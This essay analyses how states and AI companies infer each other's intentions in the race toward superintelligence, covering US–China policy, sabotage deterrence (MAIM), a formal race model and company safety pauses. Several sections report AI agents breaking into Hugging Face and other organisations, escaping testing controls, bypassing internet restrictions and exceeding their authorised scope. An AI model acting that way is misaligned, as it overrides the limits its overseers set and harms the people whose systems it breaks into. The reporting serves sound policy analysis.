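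Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against the claim that Beijing has already organised a crash programme, and weaker as a forecast. The Chinese government could change its mind about superintelligence within months if it saw American models doing remarkable things, and the data centres, engineers and power stations it had acquired for other reasons would then be useful in a race. Wide adoption could also make China more powerful than a secret laboratory would, if AI turns out to matter the way electricity did. A state that seeks growth for decades can become dominant without planning to, which is what worried Crowe about Germany.

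### What the export controls hide

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. This makes it harder to infer China's intentions from its choices, because a developer without enough chips has to economise whatever its aims. Brookings attributes the Chinese approach partly to necessity, since the export controls and a shortage of money make it nearly impossible to match American companies' computing power.

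Suppose that without the controls, 30 per cent of states racing for AGI would concentrate on cheap, efficient models, compared with 80 per cent of states that mainly wanted growth. (All figures in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio for racing is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, so an analyst who began with even odds and saw China concentrate on such models should lower the probability that it is racing to about 27 per cent. With the controls, the proportions might be 90 and 95 per cent, which would raise the ratio to about 0.95 and leave the probability at nearly 49 per cent. The controls reduce China's capability, but they also leave Americans with less evidence of its intentions.

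The *Red Flag* essay gives a Chinese view of how resources shape AI strategy. It lists abundant electricity among China's advantages and advanced training chips as a bottleneck. It expects foreign restrictions and heavy domestic demand to push China away from the Western approach of amassing compute and power, and toward one that suits its own resources. That shift might reflect a real preference or an adaptation to shortage. A country that has adapted to a shortage for several years may come to prefer the result.

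An analyst can avoid this problem by looking at choices that export controls did not force. In late 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best. According to Brookings, Beijing then limited imports of the chip to protect its own chip industry. A government racing to build superintelligence as fast as possible would probably have bought every H200 it could get. The limits suggest that Beijing values independence more than speed, or doesn't think the next two years will be decisive.

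If China expects another embargo, buying fewer American chips may be more cautious than storing them as Japan stored oil in 1941, when it feared being cut off. Unlike oil, chips lose their value within a few years as better ones appear, and Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve. A state planning to compete for dominance over twenty years would also buy fewer American chips, so China's refusal to buy them is evidence against a sprint for dominance, but we can infer little from it about China's longer-term ambitions.

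### Three hypotheses about China

Most of the evidence fits three aims. China may be seeking *dominance*, a lead large enough to let it dictate to other states. It may be seeking *growth*, using AI to get richer. Or it may want *insurance*, enough AI of its own that the United States can't coerce it or cut it off. The table gives rough judgements of how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis.

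| Observation | Dominance | Growth | Insurance | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending on chips, power and data centres | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | No |
| Cheap, efficient models | Very likely under export controls | Very likely | Very likely | No, while the controls last |
| Refusal to slow down while behind | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | No |
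| Statements that humans must control AI | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Releasing leading models for anyone to download | Possible | Likely | Likely | A little, against a secret lead |
| A national campaign to put AI in factories | Possible | Very likely | Possible | Somewhat, for growth |
| Limits on imports of American chips | Unlikely in a sprint | Possible | Likely | Yes, for insurance |
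| Scarce chips gathered in one secret state project | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Yes, for dominance |

The last row describes an observation that an analyst should look for but that nobody has publicly reported. Suppose a state seeking dominance has a 70 per cent chance of running such a project, a state seeking growth 10 per cent and a state seeking insurance 30 per cent. An analyst who thought the three aims equally likely and then found the project would raise the probability of dominance from 33 to 64 per cent.

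Failing to find the project is much less informative. If foreign spies had an even chance of detecting it, the probability of dominance after a failed search would fall only to about 27 per cent. It would fall further if they were nearly certain to detect the project. Only intelligence agencies know how good their sources are, which may be one reason why people with access to secrets and people without it persistently disagree.

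A government may pursue more than one of the three aims, and its departments may want different things. The ministry of industry may want growth, the army dominance and the security service insurance. Heuer warned against mistaking bargaining between departments for central direction, and his warning applies particularly to China's import limits. They may have been a victory for domestic chipmakers over domestic AI companies, unrelated to any view of superintelligence.

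### The United States as seen from Beijing

The substitution test, which puts one's own country in the adversary's place, is easy to apply to AI. An analyst might infer that a state is seeking dominance through AI if it leads in compute, calls AI a race it must win, uses AI in its armed forces, and tries to stop its rival from catching up. The United States fits this description better than China does.

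Most of the evidence about America's intentions comes from its own officials. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that America had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. President Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's preferred name for AI, superintelligence (SI), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We must stay ahead", as Frudd reports. By the time Brookings wrote, four American companies had announced $650 billion of spending on AI for the year, much of it on the data centres with which they hope to reach AGI.

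In an interview with the Russian newspaper AiF, *Открыто и совместно. Только так можно использовать ИИ ради общего блага*, China's ambassador to Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, described the American plan as an attempt to bind allies to the United States and preserve its dominance. According to NDTV, Chen, another Chinese official, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

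Bessent similarly called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best American defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Each man describes the other side's models as a threat and his own side's as protection, as the British memorandum of 1903 did with railways. Both could be right about the threat, since a model that can protect a power grid can also help attack one.

An American could answer that the United States has elections, a free press and companies that publish accounts of their own failures. Those differences are real, but they are not differences in capability, and some would do little to persuade Chinese officials. An official who has watched four years of chip restrictions may think America's conduct is the problem.

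The test shows that the rule doesn't distinguish a state that wants to dominate from one that is afraid of being dominated. This does not show that America is planning to dominate China, or that China is harmless. But Americans who believe their own country acts from fear need some further fact to show that China wants to dominate.

The same difference in position affected proposals to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced AI. The Global Times replied that the proposal sounded reasonable but had a "hidden agenda" of keeping China away from better hardware while America kept its lead, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). Under Kydd's model the suspicion makes sense. A leader gives up little in a pause that keeps it in front, so a leader with bad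 intentions might propose one too. An offer that included chips or inspections would have required the leader to give up more, and would therefore have been better evidence of its intentions.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a policy for rivalry between states in AI. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

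Rivals would first spy on the project, then use hackers or insiders to covertly degrade the training of its models. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or cooling of the data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. To keep such a conflict from escalating, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them, perhaps with the help of AI systems that would report violations without revealing commercial secrets. It argues that something like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and AI companies are easy to spy on.

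The policy depends on reading a rival's project correctly. Suppose sabotage costs 20 if the project really is a bid for dominance, because the rival retaliates, and 60 if it is not, because the attack starts a needless conflict. Leaving a real bid alone costs 100, and leaving a harmless project alone costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the project is a bid for dominance, sabotage is better when

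20*p* + 60(1 − *p*) < 100*p*

which means that *p* must exceed about 43 per cent. Now suppose that one large project in twenty is such a bid, and that spies raise the alarm for 80 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. After an alarm the probability is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

Seven alarms in ten are false, so a government should not act on one alone. The rate of false alarms would have to fall below about 6 per cent before a single alarm justified action.

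A defender of MAIM could say that losing control of the world would be a far greater loss than 100. At 1,000, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent, and a single alarm is enough to justify an attack. But a state would then attack many harmless projects, which would weaken deterrence, because deterrence works only if a state that holds back is safe from punishment. If China expects America to sabotage its data centres whatever it does with them, it gains nothing by holding back.

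Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made the observability objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States would have to judge progress from signs such as chips and data centres, which may not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms. Progress might also come too fast for anyone to react, or in many places at once. Intensive spying could alarm a rival, who may be unable to tell whether an agent inside a data centre is there to watch or to sabotage.

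Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information and that governments would not have to rely on satellites. A project large enough to threaten other states would employ many people, and foreign intelligence services could gain access to their messages and computers. They also thought the alternatives were worse, since a state that ignored a rival's project would have to hope that the project turned out well.

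The reply is fairly persuasive about technical progress. A stolen message could reveal that an unreleased model is writing most of the code for its successor, which no photograph would show. The reply is less persuasive about purpose, because the engineers may not know what their government will do with the result. Better security would also weaken the reply, and governments that take MAIM seriously have good reason to improve theirs.

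MAIM has one defence against this problem that earlier forms of deterrence lacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that a state hurrying towards superintelligence could lose control of it. If so, a rival would have reason to stop even a well-intentioned project, and would need to know only how close the project was to superintelligence and how well its makers could control the result. In this version of the precaution claim, the adversary's motive hardly matters. But the argument persuades only people who think the danger is real, so whether Beijing thinks so matters a good deal.

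### The Qiushi warning

An article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, gives some evidence of China's intentions. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") appeared on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so some readers may have taken it less literally. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the article's language on this danger the strongest in so authoritative an outlet.

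An official Chinese safety framework had already said in September 2024 that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, as NDTV recounts. The *Qiushi* article moved the worry from a technical document to a journal that officials read for the Party's line, but it did not call for slowing down. It also blamed unnamed countries for destroying trust between the major powers through export controls and exclusive clubs, which made it harder to cooperate on military AI.

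The warning counts somewhat against Ó hÉigeartaigh's picture of a government that thinks mainly about practical uses, since at least some people near the top of the Party take an intelligence explosion seriously. It does not show what policy they favor because of it. A government that fears superintelligence may want an agreement to prevent it, or may decide that it can't let America develop it alone.

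*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, a companion piece of 27 November on Qiushi's website (求是网, 2026), recommended building trust by starting with uncontroversial work such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. In Kydd's terms these are very small concessions, so they would be a poor guide to anyone's intentions, though they might give officials practice in working together.

### Trump and Xi on military AI

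Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to talk about AI. The American announcement described a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. According to a headline of 11 November, the Treasury secretary said that the two countries had launched it. The headline is linked from *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

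Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had proposed working together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American and Chinese accounts are compatible, but the Chinese one doesn't mention military decisions.

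In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's later understanding with Trump, that humans should stay in charge of military AI, is much broader and vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is at least formally involved in the decision. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

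Since nobody can check this promise, it should hardly change either side's estimate of the other. A channel for reporting incidents could be more useful. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. An immediate call from Washington, followed by the agent's records, would be evidence of an accident, though not proof, because a government that had attacked on purpose would be less likely to call at once and hand over the records.

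Neither government wants to slow down. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing rejected the American proposals in September while issuing its own warnings. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In December Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, sia.ru's Russian summary of a Hong Kong newspaper's report. Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals. If Chinese negotiators took the same view, each side could ask the other how it tests for such systems, and a refusal to answer would reveal more than another statement about human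 control.

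## Inferring the intentions of rival AI developers

Rivals and the public mostly worry about three intentions that a company training frontier models might have. It may be willing to skip safety work to go faster. It may want a *decisive lead*, an advantage so large that nobody could later stop it from doing as it liked. Or it may plan to break an agreement with its rivals once keeping it becomes inconvenient. Because the company has no army, an assessor who calls it hostile must mean something other than a plan to attack.

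An AI company that tests its models carefully may still hope to get far enough ahead to dictate terms to governments, and a careless one may only want to sell software. Careful testing is therefore not evidence that anyone should trust the company with a lead over its rivals.

### The less careful rival

Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous build it anyway, and often give a reason like this:

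1. If we do not build it, a rival will, at about the same time.
2. That rival will be less careful than we would be.
3. How dangerous the AI is depends largely on how careful its developer is.
4. If we build it, the careless rival is less likely to get there first, and our joining the race does not make everyone hurry so much that this benefit disappears.
5. Therefore we should build it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considers the case where the rivals are states. He writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also calls building it too fast reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

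People who predict that a rival will build the AI anyway usually infer its intention from its position in the race. They reason that the rival will try because it has the chips and engineers and would profit from arriving first. This is the inference claim applied to a company. The belief that the rival is less careful could be based on evidence about its conduct, but it is often based on little more than its being a rival. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. People at a company can misjudge this because they know their own doubts and precautions but see mainly the other company's product launches.

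*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prediction that rivals will race. It argues that no actor is guaranteed to race, and that an opponent is substantially less likely to race if the other side holds back. An actor that races because it expects its opponent to may therefore cause the opponent to start. This objection is weaker for a single company than for one of two superpowers, because if one of five racing companies drops out, the other four can keep racing.

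Even when rivals are already racing, a developer that rightly believes it is more careful than they are can raise the risk of disaster by joining, because its entry adds competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer working alone would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one 10 per cent. The careful one joins the race, and the competition adds 10 percentage points to both. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is the average of 40 and 20 per cent, which is 30 per cent, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out. If competition adds only 5 points, the risk falls to 25 per cent, and if it adds 15, the risk rises to 35 per cent.

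### How companies differ from states

Governments can punish companies. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He accuses it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

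The fines alone would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports fines of $2,500 per violation per defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The court might count them differently, and an order to stop certain tests would cost OpenAI far more.

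Courts and regulators can also extract evidence from AI developers, which they could not have done from the German Admiralty in 1907. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

AI companies also have closer ties to one another than most rival states do. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and engineers who still move between the companies know roughly how their old employers behave. The companies publish safety policies and long reports on their models, which outsiders can compare with what they later do. Some also let in auditors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now has people working with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

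### What they have in common with states

Much of what an assessor wants to know is still secret. A developer's best model may be one it has not released, and its staff risk their jobs by talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

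Commercial pressure works somewhat like fear in the security dilemma. A company that would like to be careful may cut corners because it expects to lose customers to one that isn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's leaders can also change. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, so anyone studying the board's intentions would have had to start again.

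No authority makes the companies keep their promises to each other. A court may punish OpenAI for harming the public, but it would probably not enforce a promise to Anthropic to train models more slowly. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Decoder reports that he has also called for an agency able to block dangerous models. Such an agency could enforce these promises, though a leading company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

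### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of developers racing to build the first powerful AI. It has these parts:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
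- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is its skill *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At the maximum enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters a great deal and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

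In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.1, and both teams know these figures. B has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution if that might win the race, which would give it a score of 1.1. A therefore has to keep its own score at about 1.1, which limits its safety level to 0.4. A wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If A's lead had been 1 or more, it would have taken full precautions.

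If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting its safety level by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a point of risk in the half of races the team would have won anyway, so on average the team would gain nothing.

A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to cut safety when that capability is low. Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might give the two teams, the model's formulas yield these probabilities of disaster:

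| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Knowledge of rivals makes this race more dangerous because a leader who sees a close competitor takes risks to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of everyone's capability is always safest. But when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. At an enmity of 1, a third team raises it from 0 to 33 per cent when teams know nobody's capability, and from 42 to 53 per cent when they know everyone's.

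These results depend on strong assumptions: only the first AI matters; each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount; the teams choose once, without laws or agreements; and a disaster harms the team that causes it no more than it harms everyone else. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes the last assumption. In its model, developers who cut corners may suffer a setback of their own, which becomes more likely the more often they cut corners, so their position is closer to that of a company facing action by an attorney general.

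The danger of knowing too much about rivals also depends on the developers having no agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Information about rivals may therefore be harmful in an all-out race but necessary for keeping an agreement to slow down. It would help if auditors could report on a company's precautions without revealing its models' capabilities, but a useful safety report can hardly avoid discussing them.

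All the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have the same values, yet some take great risks and others none. A developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing it, so its caution is weak evidence of how it would act with a rival close behind. Likewise, cutting corners doesn't show that a trailing developer is unusually reckless.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is close to the rule the leading team follows in the race model.

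The change gave Anthropic more freedom but lost it some of its reputation for caution. A careful company might have made the change because it believed that pausing alone would let less careful rivals overtake it, but a careless company would have wanted the same freedom, so the change is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is. It is better evidence that Anthropic's voluntary commitments last only while the company thinks them wise.

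In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly. A company that meant to break the pledge could have left it in place and kept getting credit for it until then. Crowe similarly thought that a competent German schemer would have sought Britain's friendship. But fear of lawsuits could also explain the openness. In his complaint, Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to withdraw a promise it may not keep.

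### The pauses of the summer

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

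OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models. If OpenAI keeps up this monitoring, that will be better evidence of care than the two-week pause, because a careless company would be tempted to stop once the press lost interest.

The pause came just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and almost any company would have stopped to repair its defences. Suppose that after such an incident 95 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones would pause. An assessor who began with even odds should then put the probability that OpenAI is careful at only about 54 per cent. If instead there had been no incident, and 30 per cent of careful companies but only 5 per cent of careless ones would have paused,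 the probability would be 86 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a second reason for OpenAI to slow down. The company suspected that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of skill at cyberattack, and its published safety framework required it to hold back development until it had the right safeguards. When a company follows its own rule against its commercial interest, that is some evidence of good faith. OpenAI applied the rule when it could not yet rule out the critical level, though a laxer company might have waited for proof. But OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, and by 1 September it had decided that they were.

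OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. This time the company stopped all other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The second pause was broader, but it also followed an incident, so an assessor shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

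Anthropic took longer to announce a pause. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. At the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses seem narrower and probably cost less. They were also a response to an incident in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. OpenAI's larger pause doesn't show that it was more careful, because it also had a more alarming break-in to explain.

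### A model that stayed inside

In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was probably more expensive than a fortnight's pause, because OpenAI gave up sales and risked losing customers to rivals. A less careful company might have released the model with a warning. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and after Hugging Face it could have brought more lawsuits.

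Shelving a release is weaker evidence about whether a developer wants a decisive lead. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, and a company that wanted to get far ahead might prefer to keep its best model to itself. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said that September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. To learn whether OpenAI was seeking such a lead, an assessor would need to know what its own researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra after the release was shelved.

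### Letting the evaluators in

Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These promises were very easy to make. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy before the share sale. Keeping the promises is better evidence of a company's intentions, because an evaluator with real freedom is a much greater danger to a company that has something to hide.

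Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The two most detailed sets of terms, Anthropic's with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo, differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the METR terms. The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

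| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must approve employees for substantive talks |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

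Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

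A careless company would be much less likely to accept Anthropic's terms than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's terms are the stronger evidence of care. But outside pressure explains part of both arrangements. The companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on outside assessment in late September, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that politics forced it to act. OpenAI announced its assessors on the same day California sued, but it had been negotiating contracts since at least October, so the suit can't be the reason. Trade secrets are another innocent explanation for the limits. Reuters reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open.

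On the narrower question of whether a company keeps its word, OpenAI has so far delivered less than its chief executive promised. It may still widen access, so an assessor could reasonably wait until the four-month pilot ends before deciding. The companies choose their own evaluators, so an assessor will learn more from whether a company invites back an evaluator that has published something damaging.
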